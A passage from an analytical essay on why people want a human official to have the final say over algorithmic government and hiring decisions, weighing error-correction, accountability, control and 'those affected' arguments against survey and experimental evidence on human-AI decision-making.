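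Participants in the Global Dialogue had to assume that AI was more accurate, but not that it was impartial or incorruptible. An accurate AI could still favour its owner, so supporters can fairly say that the survey did not test their best argument. A better test would tell one random group that independent auditors had found no favouritism in the algorithm's decisions, tell another that officials had taken bribes, and tell a third both. Some people would probably change their minds, especially about decisions that apply settled rules. Others would not, because they object to the algorithm's lack of self-interest and think that whoever takes a decision should have something at stake in it.

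## Wanting a human to catch errors

Perhaps the most practical reason for giving a human the final say is that algorithms make mistakes. In steps, the argument is:

1. The algorithm will get some cases wrong.
2. A human who reviews its proposals will notice some of these mistakes.
3. If she has the final say, she can correct them before they do harm.
4. She will spoil fewer correct proposals than she repairs wrong ones.
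5. So a human should have the final say.

The conclusion doesn't follow without the fourth step, which people often leave out. Steps 2 and 3 also assume a lot. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes a framework for human oversight in which effectiveness depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work.

### What the argument predicts

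If people want a human only because she catches mistakes, they should care less about having her when there are fewer mistakes to catch. Suppose the permit program gets 30 of every 100 applications wrong, and the official corrects half of these mistakes without making any of her own. She prevents 15 wrong decisions. If the program gets only 10 wrong, she prevents five, so she is a third as valuable.

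More generally, the number of mistakes she prevents per application is

e × c − (1 − e) × s,

where e is the program's error rate, c is the share of its mistakes that she corrects, and s is the share of its correct proposals that she spoils. If she corrects half of the mistakes but spoils 2% of the correct proposals, she prevents about 14 mistakes per 100 applications when the program's error rate is 30%. When the error rate is 1%, she adds one or two.

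The human reviewer should also matter less if there is another way to correct mistakes. If appeals corrected half of all wrong decisions, they would correct seven or eight of the 15 mistakes she catches, assuming they don't mainly catch the ones she misses. But someone who wants a human for another reason, such as being treated with respect, has no reason to value her less when the program improves.

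Researchers have to independently vary who decides, how often the algorithm errs and whether people can appeal to test these predictions. Most participants in the Global Dialogue ruled out sentencing by AI even if it was more accurate than humans, but the survey did not vary accuracy, so it could not show whether having a human involved matters less to people as the AI improves.

### Visas and parking permits

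Horvath and colleagues varied all three in their UK experiment, in which people chose between pairs of permit procedures. Local officials had little discretion in one of the parking tasks, because permits depended on where people lived, and a lot in the other, because permits depended on need and caring responsibilities. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to or took from the probability that people chose a procedure. An asterisk marks effects too small to distinguish from zero.

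| Change in the procedure | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy from 80% to 90% | +8 | +7 | +4 |
| Accuracy from 80% to 99% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost from £10 to £100 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Cost from £10 to £1,000 | −20 | not shown | not shown |
| Appeal no longer possible | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Human share from none to 25% | +1* | +1* | +4 |
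| Human share from none to 75% | +4 | +3 | +1* |

Horvath and colleagues conclude that cost and accuracy influenced respondents more than human involvement did. For visas, the largest improvement in accuracy had more than four times the effect of the largest increase in the human share. Where officials had a lot of discretion, people preferred a human share of 25% to a larger one, although the evidence for this is weaker than for the effects of accuracy and cost.

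The ranking depends on which levels the researchers showed. Raising accuracy by 19 points made people 18 points more likely to choose a visa procedure, or a little under one point for each point of accuracy. If the procedures had ranged only from 95% to 99% accurate, accuracy would probably have mattered about as much as the human share. Similarly, cost had an effect of 8 points when the highest cost shown was £100 and 20 points when it was £1,000.

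The experiment also tested a limited range of human involvement, because the algorithm made a quarter of the decision even when human involvement was highest. A choice between an official who decides and a program that decides alone might have produced a much larger effect. The experiment shows that people care more about reducing errors from one in five to one in a hundred than about the human share of the work, but it does not show that they care more about accuracy than about human control in general.

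It also provides a rough test of the error-correction argument. If the 4-point gain for visas came entirely from catching mistakes, it should have fallen by about 7 points, from nearly 8 at 80% accuracy, where the algorithm makes 20 mistakes per 100 cases, to less than half a point at 99%, where it makes one. Horvath and colleagues estimated a fall of 2 points with a standard error of 2, so the true change is probably between a fall of 6 and a rise of 2. Catching mistakes is therefore unlikely to be the only reason for the gain, but it could be part of it. The estimates for parking are too uncertain to test this.

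The results on appeals give slight support to the prediction. In the visa task, human involvement was worth 3 or 4 points more when no appeal was possible, but most of these differences could easily be due to chance. In the parking tasks, the differences were close to zero.

In the visa results, people who preferred to deal with an administrator in person or by phone were more likely to choose procedures with a larger human share, while keen app users hardly cared how large it was. This suggests another motive for wanting a human involved, which may have little to do with errors.

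### Job seekers and wrongful rejections

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) tested the argument more directly in a hiring experiment, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* They asked 1,919 job seekers in the United States to make eight choices each between pairs of systems that might evaluate their applications.

The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. In some systems, the AI had an advisory role, making suggestions while a human decided. In others, the AI decided alone. In a third type, the AI screened applicants first and a human decided among those who passed. The systems also differed in whether they included an explanation, the option of a human evaluation from the start, an appeal to a human after a rejection, or an independent audit for bias.

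In the table, the first column of figures gives the average effect of each feature on choice, in percentage points. The second shows how much that effect changed as the error rate rose from 10% to 30%.

| Feature | Average effect | Change as errors rise |
|---|---|---|
| Human involved, rather than AI alone | +27.2 | −4.6 |
| Appeal | +15.6 | +0.1 |
| Human option from the start | +12.9 | +0.5 |
| Explanation | +12.8 | +1.0 |
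| Bias audit | +6.8 | +1.2 |

Cutting an option's wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% made people 28.5 points more likely to choose it, about the same effect as putting a human into the decision.

The appeal provides the clearest test because its most obvious use is to reverse a wrongful rejection. If people valued it only for that, its value should have risen by nearly 16 points, from about 8 at an error rate of 10% to 23 at 30%. It actually changed by 0.1 points (90% confidence interval −2.0 to +2.2). Before looking at the data, the researchers had decided to treat any change of up to 5 points as negligible. By that standard, the changes for the appeal, the human option and the audit were all negligible.

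People did not value a human decision-maker more when systems made more errors, either. Involving a human raised the chance that people chose a system by 28.5 percentage points at an error rate of 10%, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. The drop at 30% may only reflect how the researchers measured the effect, since people chose the least accurate systems less often whoever decided. The published averages imply that people chose a system with a 10% error rate about 74% of the time if a human was involved and 45% if the AI decided alone. At a 30% error rate, the figures were about 44% and 20%. The gap in percentage points is smaller, but the odds of being chosen (the chance of being chosen divided by the chance of not being chosen) were about 3.4 times as high with a human at the 10% error rate and a little over three times as high at 30%. Measured in odds, the change was not statistically significant.

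The size of the effect is also hard to explain by error correction. Each additional percentage point of wrongful rejections reduced how often people chose a system by about 1.4 points. At an error rate of 10%, a perfect human reviewer could prevent at most ten wrongful rejections per 100 qualified applicants, which would raise support by about 14 points if the same relationship held down to zero. Human involvement raised it by twice that. Wang and colleagues warn against treating such comparisons as exact exchange rates, but a gap this large is difficult to dismiss.

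People also favored human involvement when the AI screened applicants first, even though the human never sees the applicants it rejects and so cannot correct wrongful rejections. They preferred this arrangement to AI alone by 25.7 points, compared with 28.7 points for a human who decides after the AI makes suggestions. The 3-point difference did not grow as wrongful rejections became more common. Some respondents may not have noticed that screening prevents the human from correcting these errors, but those who did had little reason to choose it as a way of catching them.

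### Can the error-correction argument survive this?

People may want a safeguard without calculating how often they will need it, just as drivers want airbags whatever the accident rate. The job seekers did pay attention to the error rate, since the increases from 10% to 20% and from 20% to 30% put them off by about the same amount. But to value an appeal more at 30%, they would have had to combine two rows of a table, and perhaps few people do that when choosing quickly between two systems.

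Wang and colleagues mention two other possibilities. People may trust appeals less when errors are common, which would cancel out the greater need for them. Or they may take the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system is better than its stated error rate. Respondents knew that re-review was available but not how often it succeeded. An experiment that also varied the success rate would distinguish these explanations from a desire for an appeal regardless of its outcome.

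It is also unclear whether respondents thought the stated error rate already included the human's corrections. If they did, they would not have expected a human to reduce it further, and error correction explains even less of the 27 points.

### From hiring to government

Hiring differs from government decisions in ways that matter here. Rejected job applicants can try another employer, an option that a homeowner who needs a city permit doesn't have. Employers also have more freedom to choose than permit offices, which must apply public rules. And the job seekers imagined being judged themselves, while most people who choose a procedure for work visas will never need one. The 27 points are therefore no guide to how much citizens want an official to decide. The weak link between wanting a human and the number of errors probably does apply to government decisions, because applicants for jobs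 and permits both risk being wrongly refused by a system they cannot inspect.

In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) asked roughly 9,000 Americans to compare decision-makers for either bank loans or the release of defendants before trial. For release decisions, each decision-maker's profile showed how often defendants it mistakenly released committed crimes, and how often it wrongly jailed White and minority defendants. On average, respondents preferred humans even when these figures were the same, though their preferences varied a great deal. The humans decided by themselves instead of reviewing an algorithm, so respondents could not have preferred them for catching its mistakes, but may have done so because they distrusted the stated figures.

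*Artificial fairness?* reports a vignette study in which either a human or an algorithm made a police decision that turned out well or badly. When the decision concerned an area, participants trusted the human more by 0.60 points on the researchers' scale, about three quarters of a standard deviation, and the gap was the same after a success as after a failure. When the decision concerned an individual, there was hardly any gap after either outcome. Failures apparently did not increase participants' preference for a human, although each vignette described a single outcome rather than an error rate.

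### Review before a decision and appeal after it

An official who reviews an algorithm's proposals can look at every case and correct a mistake before anyone suffers. An official who hears appeals may correct the same mistake, but sees only the cases that are appealed, and a defendant who appeals against detention may already be in jail.

Appeals also correct mistakes in only one direction. Suppose the permit program makes 60 mistakes in 1,000 applications, half of them wrongful refusals and half wrongful approvals. A reviewer who catches half of each corrects 30. If 20 of the 30 wrongly refused homeowners appeal and 15 of them win, appeals correct 15 mistakes and leave all the wrongful approvals in place, since nobody appeals against getting what she asked for. (Her neighbours might, if the city lets them.)

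On the other hand, an appeal can make a mistake much easier to find. The reviewer has to spot 60 wrong proposals among 1,000, while the homeowner knows her own house and has a strong reason to point out that the program measured the wrong roof. Officials who review only appeals also have far fewer files to read, so they can spend more time on each.

People seem to want both human involvement and a right of appeal. In the UK experiment, removing the appeal made people 9 to 12 points less likely to choose a system, a larger effect than any change in the human share. In the hiring experiment, human involvement mattered more than an appeal (27 points against 16), probably in part because the descriptions made clear who decided. If people want these safeguards in order to catch errors, each should be worth less when the other is available. But job seekers valued an appeal 2.5 points more when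 a human was already involved, although this difference was not statistically significant when measured in odds. At least in hiring, there is no sign that a right of appeal makes people content to let the AI decide alone.

Laws differ in the protections they provide. As Wang and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act requires organisations to have human oversight of certain recruitment systems, but applicants cannot trigger it themselves. The GDPR gives people affected by certain solely automated decisions a right to human intervention and to contest the outcome. New York City requires a bias audit of hiring tools and a notice about how to request an alternative process, but employers do not have to offer such a process.

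### Whether adding a human reduces errors

Participants in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's American study expected an algorithm with careful human review to be the most accurate procedure. Many people therefore probably believe that human reviewers make decisions more accurate by catching an algorithm's errors. Whether they do depends largely on how well they judge compared with the algorithm.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. In over 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. When humans were better than the AI at the task, the combination did better than either alone, beating the humans by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a human made its results worse by 0.54 standard deviations.

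The review describes two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that show the difference. An AI was right about 73% of bird pictures and people were right about 81%. Together they reached 90%, so adding people cut the AI's errors from 27 to 10 per 100. With fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people managed only 55%. Together they scored 69%, so adding people raised the errors from 27 to 31 per 100. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

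Those experiments mostly involved older kinds of AI. For generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The gain over people alone is a good reason to give officials a program to work with, but showing that an official improves on the program's decisions requires a comparison with the AI alone. Only 54 experiments included that comparison, and the researchers checked only a small part of the agents' work.

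A reviewer can correct only the mistakes she recognises. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong and humans were right on just 8.9% of items, and combining their answers improved on the AI alone by only 0.4 percentage points. AI assistance can also make reviewers worse at catching errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and found that those with AI assistance corrected fewer of the AI's errors, even when their overall accuracy rose. That can happen if they accept more of the AI's right answers but also more of its wrong ones.

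Officials who follow advice too readily can leave errors uncorrected, but changing the advice can also do harm. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, mostly students in Switzerland, to predict American pupils' results in a maths test. Participants chose between recommendations from an algorithm and from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept its answer, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate, and they were least likely to intervene when a recommendation was furthest from the truth.

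However, the students never found out whether their predictions were right, and nor do participants in most research on the subject. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that only ten gave any participants feedback on the correct answers. In experiments where the AI explained its answers, the human and AI together beat the better of the two alone by 0.30 standard deviations when people had feedback, and fell short by 0.31 when they did not. The gain is uncertain, and the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways, since none of them compared people who received it with people who did not. Even so, reviewers might do better in a job where they can learn from their mistakes.

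Many officials cannot find out whether their decisions were right. An official who approves a wrongful refusal may never hear of it unless the homeowner appeals. If the city sent the results of appeals to the officials who had reviewed the cases, they would get some of the feedback that participants in most of the experiments did not get, though only about refusals.

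## Wanting a human who answers for the decision

If the city's permit program made no more mistakes than the official, and she could not spot its mistakes, anyone who wanted her only to correct errors would have no reason to keep her. Answers in the Global Dialogue suggest that many people would still want to keep her. They might think that someone has to answer for a decision, that citizens should keep some control over how the state governs them, or that the people who live under a decision should make it.

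### What Norwegians said about having a human involved

*Exploring citizens' stances on AI in public services* (Schmager, Grøder and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 20 people in Norway in 2022, held while they tried a mock website for a welfare agency. The site asked for permission to use their personal data to predict how long their sick leave would last. A case handler would use the prediction as extra information, for example to avoid unnecessary meetings, so the algorithm had an advisory role. Nineteen of the 20 agreed to let their data be used.

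Participants found it reassuring that a human was involved. One asked what would happen without a human: "Where should I complain to?" Another said, "With a person, you can explain what is wrong, but you cannot AI." A third worried that a fully automated system would leave too little room for discretion.

These people want slightly different things from a human. The first wants somewhere to take a complaint, the second wants someone who listens, and the third wants someone who can make an exception. The second participant is partly worried about errors, having just said that the AI's rating might be wrong. But their reason for wanting a human would still apply if officials made as many errors as the AI, since a mistake may be easier to correct by talking to the person who made it.

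Two participants preferred to have no human involved. One of them thought that officials might give more to "pushy" people than to people who ask for little, and that it would be fairer if yelling or crying made no difference.

Interviews like these show which reasons people have in mind, but not how much each one matters, or whether people would stop wanting a human if the reason no longer applied. The website included a chart of the case handler's part in the process, which may have prompted some of the comments. Norwegians also trust their government more than most people do, and one participant said, "I don't have time to read all this, but I trust the government".

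### The argument from accountability

*Where should I complain to?* is a question about accountability. *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines accountability as answerability, which depends on three conditions: authority recognition, interrogation and limitation of power. In the permit example, this means roughly that the official accepts the council's right to call her to account, that the council can question her, and that there are limits on what she may do. An argument for giving a human the final say could then go as follows:

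1. When the state makes a decision about someone, somebody must be able to explain it and take responsibility for it.
2. An algorithm cannot take responsibility.
3. A human can take responsibility only for a decision that she had the power to change.
4. If an algorithm decides alone, no human has the power to change the individual decision before it takes effect.
5. So a human should have the final say.

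The first premise combines a demand for explanation with a demand for responsibility, and an algorithm meets the first better than the second. A program that applies a published height limit can show that a roof is 40 centimetres too high, perhaps more clearly than a busy official would. The city can retrain the program or switch it off, but it makes little sense to blame a program that has no job to lose and feels no shame.

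The third premise is the easiest to attack, because politicians already answer for decisions they have never seen. If a city handles 10,000 permit applications a year, its mayor would have to read about 40 every working day to approve each one herself. She answers instead for the rules, the staff and the way the city deals with complaints. She could answer for a program in the same way, because she chose it, knew its error rate and decided which applications it would settle. If it wrongly refuses hundreds of permits, the council or the voters can remove her.

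But the mayor can normally find out why an official refused a particular homeowner. She can ask the official for the reasons, then defend or reject them. If a program learned its rules from past cases and nobody can reconstruct how it reached a decision, the mayor can say only that it is right 99 times out of 100. That may be a good defence of the program, but the homeowner still won't know what was wrong with her roof.

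This reply shows that someone must be able to explain each decision, which is a weaker requirement than approving each one in advance. The city could let the program decide alone and have an official investigate complaints. If that official cannot work out the program's reasons, an official who approved the refusal beforehand would not have known them either. The case for advance approval is stronger when a decision causes irreversible harm, such as jailing a defendant who should have been released.

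The third premise also counts against formal sign-off, because an official with two minutes for each file has little real chance to change a decision. As Green fears, making her responsible may only protect the mayor, who bought the program and set the two-minute limit.

Some of the evidence on appeals fits the accountability argument. The job seekers in the hiring experiment did not value an appeal more when errors were common. They may have wanted someone to answer to them, or just a general safeguard. A more direct test would leave every decision to the algorithm and vary who has to explain it (the software company, an official or a minister) and to whom (the applicant, a court or parliament). If people accepted the algorithm's decisions once a minister had to answer for them, they would seem to care more about accountability than about whether a human makes the final decision.

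### The argument from control

A person can get a full explanation of a decision and still have no influence over decisions of that kind. The argument from control concerns this influence:

1. Citizens should keep some control over how the state governs them.
2. They exercise it through other people: voters elect representatives, who supervise ministers, who direct officials.
3. An algorithm that decides alone replaces officials with something that is harder to supervise and harder to remove.
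4. So a human official should keep the final say.

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* supports the third premise with principal-agent theory, which is about people (principals) who delegate a task to someone else (an agent) whose work they cannot fully observe. The public is the ultimate principal in this case. Biased data or a badly chosen objective can lead an AI agent away from what the public wants, even though it is not lazy or selfish. A government may also find it hard to stop using the AI, because if it has let its experienced staff go, it may have nobody left who can do the work.

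However, citizens have little control over many human officials. The homeowner cannot vote the permit official out of office and may not know her name. Many countries protect judges and central bankers from control by elected politicians. Elected politicians may also find a program easier to control than officials. If the council raises the height limit, the program can apply the new limit to every application from the next morning, while officials who dislike the change may delay applying it for months.

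The best reply is that reluctant officials sometimes protect citizens. They can refuse an unlawful order, talk to a journalist or resign, and a government needs many of them to cooperate before it can do much harm. A program that immediately carries out every instruction removes this protection. The reply matters more for police and immigration services than for decisions about roofs, and it justifies keeping experienced people who could refuse to cooperate or take the work back. Having them approve every decision is one way to keep them in practice, but it is expensive.

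König found opposition to replacing politicians among supporters of liberal democracy. This is consistent with the argument from control, but his survey did not ask people whether they feared losing control.

### Higher trust and less control

The experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* measured how people's sense of control changed when they read about AI handling public services. The analysis covers 1,198 people in the UK. In the human version of the text about taxes, officials do tedious checks by hand, sometimes make mistakes and can take a long time to pay refunds. In the basic AI version, an AI system first checks every return within seconds, refunds arrive much faster and administrative costs fall.

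Respondents then rated how much they agreed with two statements about losing control, one of which was that "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control". The table gives averages across the tax, welfare and bail texts.

| Measure | Human version | Basic AI version | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 3.21 | 3.71 | +0.50 | 0.40 to 0.62 |
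| Perceived loss of control (1 to 7) | 4.14 | about 4.50 | +0.36 | 0.24 to 0.48 |

AI raised trust in government by a little over a third of a standard deviation, and perceived loss of control by a quarter of a standard deviation. These results are compatible because people can trust a decision-maker they have no control over, as a patient can trust a surgeon during an operation.

Unlike the findings from the Norwegian interviews, this result does not depend on people knowing or stating their reasons. But it is unclear which part of the texts caused the result, because the AI versions also changed the speed and cost of the service. In the welfare text, the AI looks for patterns of fraud, which the human version does not mention. Some people may find that intrusive whether an AI or a human does it. On the other hand, faster payments may have made people feel better about the government and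 hidden a larger loss of control.

The tax and welfare texts also don't specify who makes the final decision. An AI that "first" checks a tax return sounds like an adviser, while one that processes every welfare application could be deciding alone. The experiment shows that people feel less in control when they read about AI doing more of the work, but the texts are unclear about the official's role, so it cannot show whether giving an official the final say would restore that sense of control. The experiments on the EU budget and wind turbines suggest that this would not fully restore it, since an algorithm's proposal lowered input legitimacy even when humans could reject it.

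The wording of the statements may also account for part of the increase. "Anonymous forces" describes a computer system fairly accurately, so some respondents may have agreed more strongly even if this didn't bother them.

Adding a warning that the government had become dependent on AI, or that people could not properly challenge or assess its decisions, raised perceived loss of control much further, to about 5.4. It also reduced trust below its level in the human version. In one warning, a human still had to sign every tax assessment but had no time to review most of them.

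The experiment also doesn't show that people want a human because they feel a loss of control. Of those who read the human version, 45.4% wanted the state to use more AI, compared with 23% of those who read the basic AI version. The researchers think the AI described in the text largely met the demand for it. The human version may also have increased that demand by making officials look slow and careless. To test whether a loss of control makes people want a human, an experiment would have to vary only control. For instance, researchers could tell one group that citizens can vote to withdraw the AI, then check whether this group cares less about having an official decide.

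### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Danaher's concept of algocracy is a philosophical version of the concern about control. For Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, the word means a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and thereby limit what the people in the system can do. It does not require machines to seize power, and it can include systems that humans supervise. His argument has two premises:

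1. Legitimate ways of making public decisions must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for people to do either.

Danaher concludes that this reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions. More accurate results would not be enough to remove the threat, because he thinks legitimacy depends on both the results and the procedure. For example, treating witnesses cruelly would be wrong even if it led to more accurate verdicts.

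Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon's warehouses. A program puts each new item wherever there is space, so unrelated products end up side by side. This saves time and reduces waste. The workers understand its purpose but cannot find anything without the program's directions. Danaher fears that governments will adopt useful systems one at a time until public decisions become equally hard to follow.

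Danaher thinks citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors an algorithm uses, though they don't need every technical detail. If an algorithm picks out likely tax evaders, for example, people need to know more than its purpose. Governments could in principle insist on algorithms that allow this, but companies and agencies often keep their systems secret, programs that learn their own rules can be hard to interpret, and each new program usually depends on many others.

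Danaher does not want to get rid of these systems, which could help understaffed tax authorities catch tax evaders and, if carefully designed, might be less biased than officials. But he doubts that human review would be enough to let governments keep these benefits without losing legitimacy. Reviewers cannot properly assess a program that nobody understands. If only experts understand it, citizens and courts have to rely on them, and Danaher thinks that power would pass to an elite. He accepts that people already defer to experts about many public decisions, but sees this as a compromise that societies should improve on if they can.

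By Danaher's standard, who has the final say matters less than whether people can understand and influence the decision. An applicant can do neither when an official approves a risk score without knowing how the program calculated it. But residents can easily understand a program that applies a published height limit, even if no official is involved, and they can influence its decisions if they have a say in the limit.

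Another remedy would be to give every citizen an AI assistant that explains the government's algorithms. Danaher objects that governments and large companies would still have far more data, and that people would depend on whoever built their assistant. People might also end up doing whatever the assistant suggested. He mentions chess teams that pair a human with a computer, where strong players can be at a disadvantage because they overrule the computer too often.

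Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opaque government is illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public, and that algorithms do not seem to be subject to such duties in the relevant sense. On this view, an official who hides her reasons may wrong the homeowner, to whom she owes an explanation, but a program has no such duty. Volkov concludes that critics of rule by algorithm need an argument other than opacity, not that such rule is legitimate.

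Critics could reply that the city still owes the homeowner an explanation whether an official or a program refuses her permit, and that it fails in this duty if it chooses a program nobody can explain. This reply keeps much of Danaher's conclusion, but it relies on the accountability of the people who chose the program.

### Decisions by the people who live under them

Many participants in the Global Dialogue endorsed the idea that "we humans are the ones affected". As an argument against letting an algorithm decide, it might go like this:

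1. The people who live under a decision should be the ones to make it.
2. An algorithm does not live under any decision. It pays no taxes, needs no house and cannot go to prison.
3. So an algorithm should not make decisions for people.

Even an algorithm that never made a mistake would have nothing at stake, so the argument could explain why some people would refuse to hand decisions to an AI however good it became.

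But judges are often unaffected by their rulings, and people usually want them to be unaffected. A judge who owns the building in an eviction case has to step aside. Officials who decide on work visas don't need a visa for their own country, and the applicants, who have the most at stake, normally cannot vote there. Taken literally, the first premise would rule out many human decisions that most people accept.

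A defender of the argument can limit the first premise to making rules. The people who live under a criminal law should choose it, usually through their representatives, but a judge with no stake in the case can apply it. An algorithm could apply it too, as long as people had made it. Answers in the Global Dialogue partly fit this version, since most participants ruled out an AI that makes the rules, but many were content with one that applies existing rules.

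However, judges rarely just apply rules. If the law allows a sentence of two to ten years, the judge has to decide how much the defendant's age or remorse should count. A defender of human judges can argue that the judge, though impartial about this defendant, lives under the same criminal law and could one day face the same charge, so she has a reason not to treat defendants in a way she would find intolerable herself. An algorithm could learn to predict how ten years in prison affects people, but it could never be sent to prison itself.

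This reply works less well for visas, where officials will never be in the applicant's position. It also assumes that judges imagine themselves in the dock, which may be hard for those whose lives have little in common with the defendant's.

The Global Dialogue shows that people agree with the idea, but it doesn't show that the idea affects which procedures they accept. An experiment could test this by asking people to rate three equally accurate deciders: an official who lives on the homeowner's street, an official from another city, and a program. If it matters to people that the decider is affected by the decision, they should rate the local official above the one from another city. If they rate the two officials equally and both above the program, they must want a human for another reason.

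Even if the argument is right, it does not especially favour giving an official the final say. The permit official may live miles away, while the homeowner and her neighbours will see the new roof every day. A vote among the residents would fit the first premise better. But the homeowner wants a bedroom and the neighbours want their sunlight, so the city may have good reason to leave the decision to someone with no stake in it.
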